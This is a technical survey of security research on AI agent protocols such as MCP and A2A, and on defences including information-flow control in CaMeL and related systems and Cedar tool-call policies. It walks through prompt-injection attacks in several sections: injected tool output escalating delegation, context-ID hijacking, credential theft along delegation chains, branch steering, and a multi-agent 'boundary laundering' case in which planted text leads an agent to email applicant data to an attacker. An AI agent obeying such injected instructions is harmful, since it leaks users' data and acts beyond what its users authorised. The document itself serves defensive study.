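The team confirmed 12 of the 35 specification-level failures in implementations. That count may be too low, because the paper's summary of its software tests lists seven more as failing in both the specification and the implementation, two in the Agent Network Protocol and five in the Agent Client Protocol. Including them would bring the total to 19. It is also unclear how many of the 35 came from model checking. TLC found counterexamples to 24 invariants in the five single-protocol models, so several of the failures appear to rest on a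 weak or missing clause, without a counterexample trace.

Of the 80 implementation tests, 64 cover the five protocols' SDKs, nine cover combinations of protocols and seven cover official MCP servers. In one case the software was safer than the model. MCP's session layer failed a check on secure defaults, but the web transport underneath it compensated.

Zheng and colleagues classify each finding by the specification text behind it, because a failed check does not always mean that someone broke a rule. Their clearest example of a broken MUST comes from the protocol's November 2025 revision, which requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Five texts containing injected instructions passed through the MCP SDK unchanged. Three official servers, which fetch web pages, query a database and manage code, also passed on all eleven injected texts that the team tried.

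Whether this is a violation depends on the meaning of "sanitize", which the three-word requirement does not define. A server can strip out hidden markup or control characters, but it cannot reliably identify which English sentences in a web page a model will treat as instructions, and deleting everything suspicious would make a fetch server less useful. The finding is fair because the servers did not change the text at all, although full compliance may be impossible under the strictest reading. The tests show only that the text arrives intact, not how often a model obeys it.

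User consent is only a SHOULD in MCP, so a host that never asks for it ignores a recommendation but breaks no requirement. The team found no rule on delegation in A2A, not even a recommendation. TLC produced a trace in which one agent delegates a capability and the recipient passes it on beyond the scope of its original grant. An SDK that allows this still follows the specification. Sanitisation calls for a bug report to the SDK's maintainers, consent needs stronger wording in the specification, and delegation needs a new rule.

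The most severe finding for a single protocol also involves a weak rule. The Agent Client Protocol doesn't restrict where a coding agent can write files, and it makes permission for tool calls optional (a MAY). Text planted in a code repository could therefore lead the agent to change security settings outside the project.

### When protocols meet

Zheng and colleagues also built eight models that connect two protocols, or two copies of the same protocol, through a bridge, which is any program that carries information between them, often the agent's own host. Each model lists what the bridge may do, such as write to the model's context, read files or use the network, so a counterexample shows which permission made the failure possible.

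In the combined model of MCP and A2A, the violating trace begins with a tool result that contains injected text. The bridge carries the text into A2A, where a delegation then gives another agent more authority than it originally held. Neither protocol's audit records cover the bridge, so there is no complete record of the escalation. Modelling either protocol alone would show only part of the attack, either the unsanitised text in MCP or the unlimited delegation in A2A.

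Across the eight models, the team wrote 43 security obligations and found counterexamples to 30. The ratio needs careful interpretation because 12 of the 43 are controls on the bridge itself, such as the requirement that it not fabricate a login. Only two of the eight pairings, MCP with MCP and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, have software evidence, and the results for the other six apply only to the models.

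Comparison with an earlier paper shows how much such ratios depend on the choice of obligations. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026), by two of the same authors, introduced the eleven checks and the method of replaying counterexamples. It reported 33 specification-level findings, 42 software tests and five combined models, in which 20 of 21 invariants failed. *AgentThread* adds more tests, three more combinations, explicit limits on what a bridge may do and records of who is responsible for each control. The failure rate for combinations fell from 95% to 70%, but nothing suggests that the protocols improved in between.

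The single-protocol totals of 33 and 35 are not comparable either, because ANP refers to a different protocol in each paper. *AgentRFC* uses it for the Agent Negotiation Protocol, a white paper it describes as the least mature of the five. The later paper uses it for the Agent Network Protocol, which has the strongest built-in security mechanisms in that study.

### Controls without an owner

For four of the protocols, Zheng and colleagues recorded who is supposed to provide each control and whether the SDK enforces it. They made 35 such records and identified 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the specification assigns responsibility but the SDK contains no mechanism for carrying it out. Only one security control had both an owner and working enforcement, the identity check in the Agent Network Protocol. (Some checks on message format and sessions also worked, but the team counts those as structural.)

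No specification assigned anyone responsibility for what happens between protocols. In Snyk's attack, the missing control is the guard on `SendOut`, which neither server can apply because neither has a record of what the other has returned. MCP's general principles come fairly close to assigning this responsibility to hosts, which "must not transmit resource data elsewhere without user consent". But this lower-case "must" is again non-binding, and an MCP "resource" is a particular kind of data that a server offers, which need not include a file returned by a tool.

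The host is the natural party to take responsibility because it receives both the page and the file. A protocol can reasonably leave the design of a consent screen to the application, but it is less reasonable to leave out a rule on which the safety of every connected server depends. The gap also makes such flaws hard to report. Zheng and colleagues point out that there is an obvious recipient for a report of a flaw in one protocol, while a flaw in a combination may involve several projects, each of which can correctly reply that its own part works as designed.

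### Eleven missing rules in A2A

Lotfi and colleagues used two of Anthropic's language models to extract statements from version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification. One pass collected definitions, such as the states a task can be in, and a second collected sentences containing MUST, SHOULD or similar words. After merging the results and checking them against the source, the team had 929 statements. Of the total, 646 describe the structure of data, for instance which fields a message needs, and cannot move the protocol from one state to another. The team used the other 283 to build a finite-state machine, a model with a fixed list of states and the transitions between them. Each transition has a starting state, a condition, a trigger, an effect and a final state.

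The first version of the state machine had 245 transitions, many of them duplicates, because a specification often describes the same step in several places. Merging these left 37 states and 76 transitions, covering the process from an agent's discovery to the end of a task. People reviewed the output between stages. One complete run cost about $41 in model fees, whereas an earlier project on mobile-phone protocols needed about 2,800 hours of expert annotation.

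A language model then searched the state machine for suspicious features, such as a sensitive step without an authorisation check. Further checks tested whether each candidate attack followed valid transitions, whether a fully compliant party could carry it out, and whether the missing rule appeared anywhere else in the specification. Eleven vulnerabilities passed these checks and a review by three of the authors. The team also checked three of them with conventional tools, one with TLA+ and two with a similar language called Alloy. Each formal model included A2A's existing protections and still produced a counterexample, which disappeared once the team added the proposed rule. The other eight vulnerabilities rest on the language model's analysis and the authors' review.

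One of the three concerns conversation contexts. An A2A agent can remember a conversation across several tasks and label it with a `contextId`. A task belongs to the client that created it, but a context has no owner. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has discussed prices and approvals with a supplier's agent under a certain `contextId`, and another authenticated client of the supplier starts a new task with that identifier. The supplier's agent confirms that the task and context are consistent, then answers using the purchasing agent's history. The intruder's messages also become part of that history and can distort later answers.

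The attacker has to know a valid identifier, which may be difficult if identifiers are long and random. But secrecy is a weak substitute for an ownership check, and A2A does not require servers to bind each context to its creator and reject anyone the creator has not authorised. The GitHub user amit-raut reports the same flaw in version 0.3.25 of A2A's Python SDK and rates it as high severity in a proposed patch, *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*.

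Another vulnerability arises when agents pass a task along a chain. A2A establishes identity separately for each connection, so an agent knows who called it but not who started the task. Suppose a user gives agent A a task, A delegates it to B, and B delegates it to C. Agent C needs a password or token for an outside service and sends an authorisation request back up the chain. When the request reaches the user, it appears to come from A and does not identify C or show how long the chain is. The user obtains the credential and sends it down the chain, where a dishonest B can copy and reuse it.

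A2A does not require a task to carry the original user's identity and the chain of delegation in signed form. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token for this, along with credentials that only the intended recipient can use. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, already proposes carrying the requester's identity through A2A calls in short-lived signed tokens.

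### The recall behind an F1 score of 84.6%

Over five discovery runs, the pipeline proposed 17 different candidate vulnerabilities, and its automatic checks rejected one. The authors reviewed the remaining 16 and found 11 real vulnerabilities, one duplicate and four false alarms, in which an existing rule already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of the 15 reported flaws were real, a precision of 73.3%.

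Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds. They do not state the recall, but it follows from the formula. With *TP* true findings, *FP* false alarms and *FN* missed flaws,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*) = 22 / (26 + *FN*)

and this equals 84.6% only if *FN* is zero. The score thus assumes a recall of 100%. The only flaws that could have counted as missed were real ones among the pipeline's own 17 candidates, and its checks had wrongly rejected none of those. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's vulnerabilities to compare with. If the specification contains ten more that the pipeline never proposed, the true F1 score is 61%. The precision figure is informative, but the F1 score adds nothing to it.

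The team tested its extraction method against an independent benchmark of 14 older protocols whose state machines experts had already drawn. When a language model matched differently worded labels, the method recovered 104 of 108 states and 210 of 297 transitions. Under the benchmark's own stricter matching, the method's average recall for transitions was 48%. Since the pipeline missed this many transitions in familiar protocols, it probably missed some in A2A too, and it cannot find attacks that depend on missing transitions.

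In the baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 received the specification directly, without a state machine, and was asked to find attacks under the same conditions. Two runs produced nine candidates. All nine failed the verification stage, mostly because the specification already prohibited a step in the attack. This is good evidence that a single prompt was not enough for that model, but weaker evidence that the state machine made the difference, because the full pipeline also had more discovery runs, smaller tasks and repeated searches of the specification. A fairer comparison would keep all of these and remove only the state machine.

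### How far the method can be trusted

Both of Zheng's studies use small models. In AgentThread, TLC explored at most 12 operations, and the MCP model had three sessions, three tools and eight messages. Zheng and colleagues argue that larger numbers would mostly repeat the same patterns, and that the attacks seen so far need only one or two servers. The small size doesn't undermine the failures, since a counterexample in a small model is still a counterexample. The ten passes and the 13 obligations without counterexamples are less certain, because a flaw might appear only with a fourth session or a thirteenth operation.

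Unbounded analysis is possible for some properties. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Tamarin, a prover that reasons about any number of simultaneous sessions. It checks 86 cases in four protocols through which agents pay for goods and services, reproducing 46 known or calibration cases and finding 40 new inconsistencies. Before accepting a result, it confirms that the model can complete the relevant payment or service, because a rule such as "no delivery without payment" holds trivially in a model that never delivers anything.

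Invariants also cannot express that something eventually happens. A system that accepts a request and then waits forever may never enter a forbidden state. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) covers this with formulas such as

AG(MCP_Call → AF(MCP_Response))

which requires every call to an MCP server to receive a response at some point. Two of the eleven A2A vulnerabilities are of this type: agents can delegate in a circle until all of them are waiting, and a task that pauses for more input has no time limit.

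A larger concern is that the model may leave out relevant parts of the specification. AgentThread's description of A2A has 17 clauses and six transitions, compared with 929 statements and 76 transitions in the study by Lotfi and colleagues. Its description of MCP has 37 clauses, whereas *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) counts 275 in a mid-2025 revision. The studies define a clause differently and use different versions, and a security model does not need every formatting rule. Still, AgentThread's validator can catch only clauses that the software invented, not those it missed. If the extraction overlooks a sentence that forbids an attack, the model will contain a flaw that the specification does not have. The four false alarms that passed the automatic checks in the A2A study show that this risk is real.

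The choice of invariants matters at least as much. One of AgentThread's checks follows a rule printed in *AgentRFC*, that a closed session must leave its credential revoked. MCP fails it. But an access token normally outlives a connection so that the user does not have to log in again each time, and many engineers would consider this a feature. The printed rule for delegation is

∀*a*, *b*: *a* ≠ *b* ⇒ delegation[*a*][*b*] ⊆ original_caps[*a*]

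so an agent may pass on only capabilities that it originally had. Read literally, this forbids a booking agent from handing a payment task to a hotel's agent if its own authority to pay came from a travel agent, even when the user allowed the whole chain. Zheng and colleagues are open about this problem, and their labels separate violations of the specification from departures from their own security model. A reader who sees only the total of 35 loses that distinction. Jiang and colleagues reduce the risk by deriving each property from the protocol's documents and fixing it before the prover runs, while the A2A study counts only violations of goals that the specification states.

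AgentThread's MCP results also describe an older protocol, because the team analysed the November 2025 revision and version 1.26.0 of the SDK. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists sessions and the opening handshake as removed in the July 2026 revision, so the invariant about closed sessions no longer applies. The findings on sanitisation and consent remain relevant, because the July text still uses MUST for sanitisation and SHOULD for consent.

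The redesign also creates a risk that a session-based model could not have included. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier that the language model includes in its next call. This resembles A2A's `contextId`, and a server that trusts the identifier alone would have the same flaw. The Model Context Protocol recommends that servers with logins check on every call that the caller is authorised to use the identifier, but this advice is in a non-normative section, so servers are not required to follow it.

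### Replies from maintainers

Lotfi and colleagues reported the ownerless contexts and the lost identities to the A2A project and proposed rules for both. The project's Technical Steering Committee replied and is working with them on changes to the specification. Zheng and colleagues report no response from any maintainer. In March, Zheng and Zhang withheld details of some findings because disclosure was still in progress.

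In related work, Yang and colleagues compared the ten official MCP SDKs with the specification and flagged 1,265 potential risks. These were too many to report one by one, so they submitted a random sample of 26. MCP's maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority, then invited the team to contribute its tool to a proposal for shared conformance tests. Such tests could check every SDK against the rules already in the specification, but they couldn't cover a missing rule until someone added it.

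## Proofs that untrusted text cannot steer a tool call

The guard that fixed the small model of Snyk's attack treats the whole context as one unit, so it can block a message unrelated to the web page or the files the agent has read. Information-flow control is more precise because it attaches a label to each value in a program and updates the labels as the program runs. A check before a tool call can then depend on where that call's arguments came from. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical basis in 1976. Since 2025 several teams have applied information-flow control to AI agents, and one has proved that the text of an email cannot change chosen parts of a tool call, however the model responds to that text.

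### Labels for trust and secrecy

Labels usually record whether a value is trusted or untrusted and whether it is public or secret, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, write a label as a set of warnings, with U for untrusted and S for secret. A trusted public value has the empty label {}, a stranger's web page has {U}, and a private contract has {S}. When a program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the result gets the warnings of both:

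label(*z*) = label(*x*) ∪ label(*y*)

A summary of the web page and the contract therefore has the label {U, S}. Ordinary computation never removes a warning, and neither does a language model that rewrites the text.

Programs can also leak information through their decisions. Suppose a program sends the word "yes" if a secret salary exceeds 100,000 and "no" otherwise. Both words are public constants, but the recipient learns something about the salary. A thorough system therefore keeps a further label, *pc* (for "program counter"), which collects the warnings on every condition that led to the current step. Before the program calls a tool *f* with arguments *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the system checks that

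*pc* ∪ label(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ label(*x*ₙ) ⊆ limit(*f*)

where the limit is the set of warnings that the tool accepts. A tool with the limit {S} accepts secrets but rejects anything untrusted. Developers can also set a separate limit for each argument. The calculation takes the limits and the starting labels as given, so a wrong label on a data source makes every later check unreliable.

### Reading one email and sending another

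Suppose a user asks an agent to send a meeting reminder to whoever wrote the last email, and to include the door code from a private note. (Garby and colleagues use a version without the door code.) The email comes from outside, so it is labeled U, for untrusted. The send tool has two rules: the subject and body must be free of U, and a body labeled S may go only to an address on an approved list.

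| Step | New value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The user types the request | Request | {} |
| A model writes a program from the request alone | Program and its fixed wording | {} |
| The program fetches the last email | Email text | {U} |
| A separate model call extracts the sender's address | Recipient | {U} |
| The program sets the subject | "Meeting reminder" | {} |
| The program reads the note | Door code | {S} |
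| The program adds the code to its fixed wording | Body | {} ∪ {S} = {S} |
| The program calls the send tool | Recipient, subject, body | {U}, {}, {S} |

The subject and body pass the trust rule. Because the body is secret, the tool checks the recipient against the list, and it blocks the message if the email has caused the model to extract an attacker's address that is not on the list. Without the door code, the body would have the label {} and the tool would send the reminder to any address. If the program had asked a model to compose the reminder from the email's text, the body would have the label {U}, and the tool would reject even a legitimate reminder.

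### CaMeL and FIDES

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal for a pattern that uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the tools' output. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns a value in a specified form, such as an email address, but has no tools.

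An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and keeps two tags on every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the value's sources and its permitted readers, and CaMeL calls them capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call. One policy allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

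Separating the models would alone have stopped Snyk's attack. The hidden paragraph would have been stored in a variable, and the program, written before the page arrived, would have had no step that opens the list of user accounts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can make only the tool calls laid out in a program derived from trusted information. An attacker can still change the data in a planned call, such as the recipient above, and CaMeL relies on its policies to catch that. The definition also counts tool descriptions as trusted, so the guarantee does not cover attacks through a description, such as the WhatsApp one.

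FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), keeps the usual loop in which a model reads one result before choosing the next call. Girrens and Wang (2026) report in *SPA* that it gives the planning model's context a single label, which combines the labels of everything the model has seen. It checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the arguments. A single label is simple, but one email is enough to make the whole context untrusted. In the reminder example, the send tool would then reject every subject and body that the planner wrote. FIDES therefore hides selected results from the planner and leaves them to a quarantined model. Its advantage over CaMeL is that the planner can still revise its plan after reading a trusted result.

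Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with the first formal statements of what such a planner guarantees. The planner satisfies noninterference (defined in the next part) for trust, but only a weaker property, explicit secrecy, for secrecy. Explicit secrecy ignores leaks through decisions, so the salary program would satisfy it. Leaking one yes-or-no answer may be tolerable, but a program that tests a secret piece by piece in a loop can reveal all of it.

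### The noninterference theorem

Noninterference compares two runs. Let *k* be the set of warnings on data that an observer may see. Two programs *e*₀ and *e*₁, each including its input data, are indistinguishable at *k*, written *e*₀ ∼ₖ *e*₁, if they differ only in parts with some warning outside *k*. The property in the February 2026 version of Garby and colleagues' paper is that for all such pairs and every *k*,

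*e*₀ ⇓ *C*₀, *V*₀ and *e*₁ ⇓ *C*₁, *V*₁ ⇒ *C*₀ ∼ₖ *C*₁ and *V*₀ ∼ₖ *V*₁

where ⇓ means that the program runs to completion, *C* is the resulting conversation with the model and *V* is the program's result. To study attacks on trust, set *k* = {S}. If two runs differ only in their untrusted emails and both finish, every part of the result without a U is the same in both. Setting *k* = {U} gives the matching guarantee that secrets do not affect public results.

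The theorem concerns LLMbda, a very small programming language that the team built by extending the lambda calculus, a mathematical theory of functions. The added operations are for prompting a model, working in a temporary copy of the conversation, and clearing the conversation. The conversation also has a label. The proof's only assumption about the model is that it always gives the same reply to the same conversation, so the proof holds even for a model that obeys every injected instruction.

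The important step in the proof is a call to the model. The reply takes the combined label of the conversation and the prompt, and before the call the interpreter erases any part of the prompt whose warnings exceed that label. If the label lies within *k*, the two runs send identical text and get identical replies. If it does not, the replies may differ, but both have a warning that hides them from the observer. The other language constructs preserve indistinguishability in a similar way, and induction extends the result to whole programs.

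Testing a value's label can itself leak information. An observer who sees only public data cannot tell a moderately secret value from a highly secret one, but a test for "at most moderately secret" returns a visible yes for the first and a visible no for the second. The theorem therefore covers only programs that never test labels, programs that use only one non-empty label, and programs whose tests either halt on failure or return a suitably labelled answer. Tests that halt on failure suit a send tool, which can stop without sending.

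In the paper's email example, the theorem guarantees that no change to the incoming email can alter the reminder's subject or body. It does not protect the recipient, which has the label U. An attacker who gets the quarantined model to return a different address can receive the reminder in place of the intended recipient. A rule requiring a trusted recipient would stop this, but it would also stop the task, because the user asked for an address taken from an email. The attacker may also be able to prevent the reminder from being sent, because the theorem does not cover runs that never finish. The theorem also does not establish that the generated program does what the user asked.

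In a July 2026 version, the team removed the assumption of identical replies. The new theorem compares the probabilities of visible outcomes and again ignores differences in whether a run finishes. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

### Gaps in the original CaMeL

The CaMeL paper contains no proof, and its authors named formalisation as a crucial next step. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies. This invented fragment has the kind of structure that causes the trouble:

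```python
is_urgent = False
if "urgent" in email_text:
    is_urgent = True
```

If the email lacks the word, the assignment inside the `if` never runs, so `is_urgent` can keep the trusted label of the constant `False` even though the email's author determined its value. LLMbda avoids this problem because its conditionals return a value, which receives the condition's label whichever branch runs. A program can overwrite only the conversation, and the interpreter halts if the program tries to do so inside a branch that depends on more restricted data.

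CaMeL's retries also leak information. CaMeL tries again when a program fails, and whether a policy blocks a call can depend on private or untrusted data. The kind of noninterference described above allows a small leak when a single run halts. A retry loop passes information from that halt to the next attempt and can do so repeatedly, which may reveal information about the data to a planner that never reads it directly.

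The most serious limitation is branch steering, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identified in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Suppose a plan pays an invoice if the supplier's email confirms delivery and otherwise asks the user. A false confirmation triggers the payment without adding any instruction to the plan. On a screen, a fake button can have the same effect. An attacker has many branches to choose from, because plans for screen-based agents need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for agents with ordinary tools, and roughly half of their steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses.

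*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) therefore distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity. Data-flow integrity requires that untrusted data neither select a branch nor set the security-critical arguments of an external action. Garby and colleagues found an extreme case when they reran CaMeL with its policies off. A user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. The file's author could then choose any tool, and two attacks succeeded. Control-flow integrity held because every call was in the plan, but it gave no protection because the plan allowed every tool.

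LLMbda's *pc* label addresses branch steering because every step inside the `if` inherits the warning on the condition. A payment tool that requires trusted input would therefore reject the payment whether the confirmation was true or false.

### CaMeL for several agents

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee does not hold when one protected agent calls another. They built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

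1. The database agent returned the entry, and its privileged model never saw the text.
2. The coordinating agent also handled the text as data, but its program inserted the resulting summary into a message to the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

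The team calls this boundary laundering and proved that it is hard to avoid. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to return any tool's result, or to use that result in its next call, including a call to another agent. Then in any system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, some request makes one agent's plan depend on untrusted data. The proof is short and relies mostly on this assumption, but ordinary agents satisfy it.

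The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a `message` and a set of `variables`. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the message, and its program fetches the variables when it runs. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and each variable keeps its tags when it passes between agents. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The demonstration with the job applicants is stronger evidence for the new design than the 0.2-point difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so these attacks are a poor test of how much the best models benefit.

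The guarantee applies to systems where every agent has exactly one parent. An A2A agent may serve many clients and remember earlier conversations, and the authors leave these cases to future work. Multi-CaMeL avoids that leak because it never retries a failed program, but it inherits the interpreter's missed dependencies and still permits branch steering.

### Rules that cover a whole plan

A CaMeL policy sees one call at a time, so it cannot easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated". CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues released in September 2026, checks rules of this kind before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, marks each argument as trusted or tainted, and gives the result to a model checker called nuXmv. The ticket rule becomes

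AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

where AG means "in every state on every path" and AF means "at some point on every path". Their worked example is close to the reminder task. A program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends a message there. The rule is

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

and nuXmv finds a path on which the send tool gets a tainted recipient. CaMeLoT turns that path into a plain-English explanation and asks the privileged model to repair its program. Applied to the LLMbda example, this rule would close the gap by rejecting the plan, and the repair would need an address from a trusted source, such as the user. Feedback is safer here than in CaMeL's retry loop because no tool has run yet, so the explanation cannot contain anything a tool returned.

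CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that the team tried. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to enforce them. For the same reason, CaMeLoT leaves secrecy almost entirely to CaMeL. It also checks every path regardless of branch and loop conditions, so it may reject a safe plan. In a security-operations scenario, it caught all seven unsafe plans while a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the team had deliberately based the plans on rules that CaMeL cannot express.

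### Data kept for a later request

Attacks can be delayed when an agent remembers its results. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks for an invoice on Monday and on Tuesday tells the agent to pay it. If the invoice contains a false account number or a hidden instruction, the harm may not occur until the second request.

SPA, their August 2026 design, stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description for the planner. The description covers the result's format, its purpose and the request that produced it, so on Tuesday the planner can tell that an invoice is available without reading it. The program retrieves the value only when it runs, and the value keeps its original label, so the account number is still untrusted, as it was on Monday.

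The planner writes one complete program for each request, in a language with only six kinds of step. SPA checks all the labels, including *pc*, before any tool runs. If a check fails, SPA ends the request without asking for a new plan. This avoids leaks through retries, but it rules out the repairs that CaMeLoT allows.

SPA also has an optional mode meant to defend against hostile tool descriptions. A model first invents descriptions of the tools that the request seems to need, and the planner writes its program using those descriptions. A later stage matches them to the installed tools, so the planner never reads a description that a server wrote. In practice the matching often fails, which Girrens and Wang identify as the main limit on the mode's usefulness.

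### The cost in completed tasks

In 2025 the developers of FIDES reported a modest loss of completed tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's original loss in similar terms. Later measurements show larger losses when the label rules are on. Most of them use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The table includes TypeGuard, which applies similar rules through the programming language Haskell, because Garby and colleagues cite its results for comparison.

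| System and tasks | Completed without label rules | Completed with label rules |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, workplace chat | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| SPA, all AgentDojo tasks | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, tasks spread over several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

In each row, the rules stop the system from completing between 44% and 47% of the tasks it could complete without them. The figures are similar partly because the rows share a benchmark, in which many tasks require the agent to act on outside data, for example by paying a bill that arrives in a file.

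Writing the whole plan in advance also reduces how many tasks an agent completes, even without policies. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies on industrial maintenance tasks, its completion rate was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than that of unprotected agents. For the two strongest models the loss was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL added less than one more point. Better models can anticipate more of what a program will need, so this loss will probably keep shrinking, but they cannot complete tasks that the policies forbid. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL's banking tasks with its policies on for two models, and both completed 37.5%.

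Their own solution is endorsement, an explicit step in which a program marks an untrusted value as trusted. The model must include this step in its plan before it sees any outside data. With endorsement, their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, both on a task in which the user told the agent to pay whatever bill was in a file and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, the agent blocks that attack but also refuses to pay the genuine bill, because the genuine and fake bills arrive in the same file with the same label. TypeGuard's developers suggest asking the user to confirm such actions, which brings back approval fatigue.

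## Permission policies checked by solvers, and the labels they need

Information-flow control tracks where a tool's arguments came from, but people still have to decide what each tool may accept. In CaMeL, they write those limits as short Python functions. Python can express almost any rule, so software can rarely determine everything that a set of Python functions allows. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed Cedar, a more restricted policy language, so that a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, can check policies against every possible request at once. AWS and several research teams now use Cedar to control which tools an agent may call and with which arguments.

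### How Cedar decides a tool call

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a request by four parts. The principal is the person or program asking, the action is the operation, the resource is what the operation affects, and the context is a record of other facts about the request. AWS's AgentCore Gateway, which sits between agents and their MCP tools, applies this scheme to tool calls. In the examples in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the user is the principal, the tool is the action, the gateway is the resource, and the tool's arguments are in the context.

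The invented policy below follows that pattern for a user, Ana, whose agent has one tool that converts files to text and another that sends email.

```cedar
// Ana's agent may convert files in the project folder
permit (principal == User::"ana", action == Action::"file_to_text", resource)
when { context.input.path like "/home/ana/project/*" };

// It may send email to colleagues
permit (principal == User::"ana", action == Action::"send_email", resource)
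when { context.input.recipient like "*@example.org" };

// Nobody may use a path that contains two dots
forbid (principal, action == Action::"file_to_text", resource)
when { context.input.path like "*..*" };
```

The asterisk in a pattern matches any text. Cedar allows a request *r* under one condition:

allow(*r*) ⇔ (some `permit` matches *r*) ∧ (no `forbid` matches *r*)

| Request | `permit` matches | `forbid` matches | Decision |
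|---|---|---|---|
| Convert `/home/ana/project/plan.html` | Yes | No | Allow |
| Convert `/home/ana/diary.html` | No | No | Deny |
| Convert `/home/ana/project/../../../etc/passwd` | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Email `eve@attacker.example` | No | No | Deny |
| Fetch any web page | No | No | Deny |

Cedar denies the diary and the web page by default, because no rule permits them. The path with the dots starts in the project folder but leads out of it to the computer's list of accounts. A permission matches this path, but so does a prohibition, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. The order of the rules makes no difference, so a security team can add a prohibition without reviewing everything others have permitted.

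The model generates the arguments, so injected text can influence them, but it can't influence the principal if facts about the user come from a signed login token, as AWS recommends. Cedar applies the same test to any path the model requests, even if an attacker prompted the request. The gateway also uses the policy to shorten the list of tools it gives the model, leaving out any tool whose calls would be denied whatever the arguments.

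Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues explain in *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Ignoring a permission is safe because the request stays denied, but ignoring a prohibition can let through a request that should be blocked. If someone had mistyped the field as `context.input.pth` in the last rule above, the rule would fail every time and the path with the dots would get through. Cedar's validator finds such mistakes in advance by comparing the policy with a schema, which lists the actions and the fields that each one uses. AWS generates this schema from the MCP tool definitions.

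### One question about every request

An administrator could test the policy on a few hundred paths, but tests only find mistakes in the cases that someone thought to include. Cedar's symbolic compiler instead translates the policy into a formula for an SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which looks for strings, numbers and sets that make the formula true. To find out whether any request outside the project folder can succeed, the administrator asks for a path *x* that the policy allows and that does not begin with the folder's name. Let *in*(*x*) mean that *x* begins with `/home/ana/project/`, and *dots*(*x*) that it contains two dots. The formula is

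*in*(*x*) ∧ ¬*dots*(*x*) ∧ ¬*in*(*x*)

No path can both begin and not begin with the folder's name, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which is a proof for paths of any length.

Suppose a colleague then permits software manuals with the pattern `*/manuals/*`, and let *man*(*x*) mean that *x* matches it. The formula becomes

(*in*(*x*) ∨ *man*(*x*)) ∧ ¬*dots*(*x*) ∧ ¬*in*(*x*)

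which has solutions such as `/home/bob/manuals/salaries.txt`. The solver returns one of them as a counterexample, and the administrator can see that the new rule reaches into other people's folders. For the example applications that Cutler and colleagues studied, encoding and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

The same method compares two versions of a policy. In an AWS example, a shop's agent may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited editions. An editor adds a condition so that the limited-edition exception applies only to orders above 200 items. This loosens the rule, although it looks stricter, because the agent can now discount an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive". AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes the opposite case, in which splitting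 one rule into three locked people out of their own private photos.

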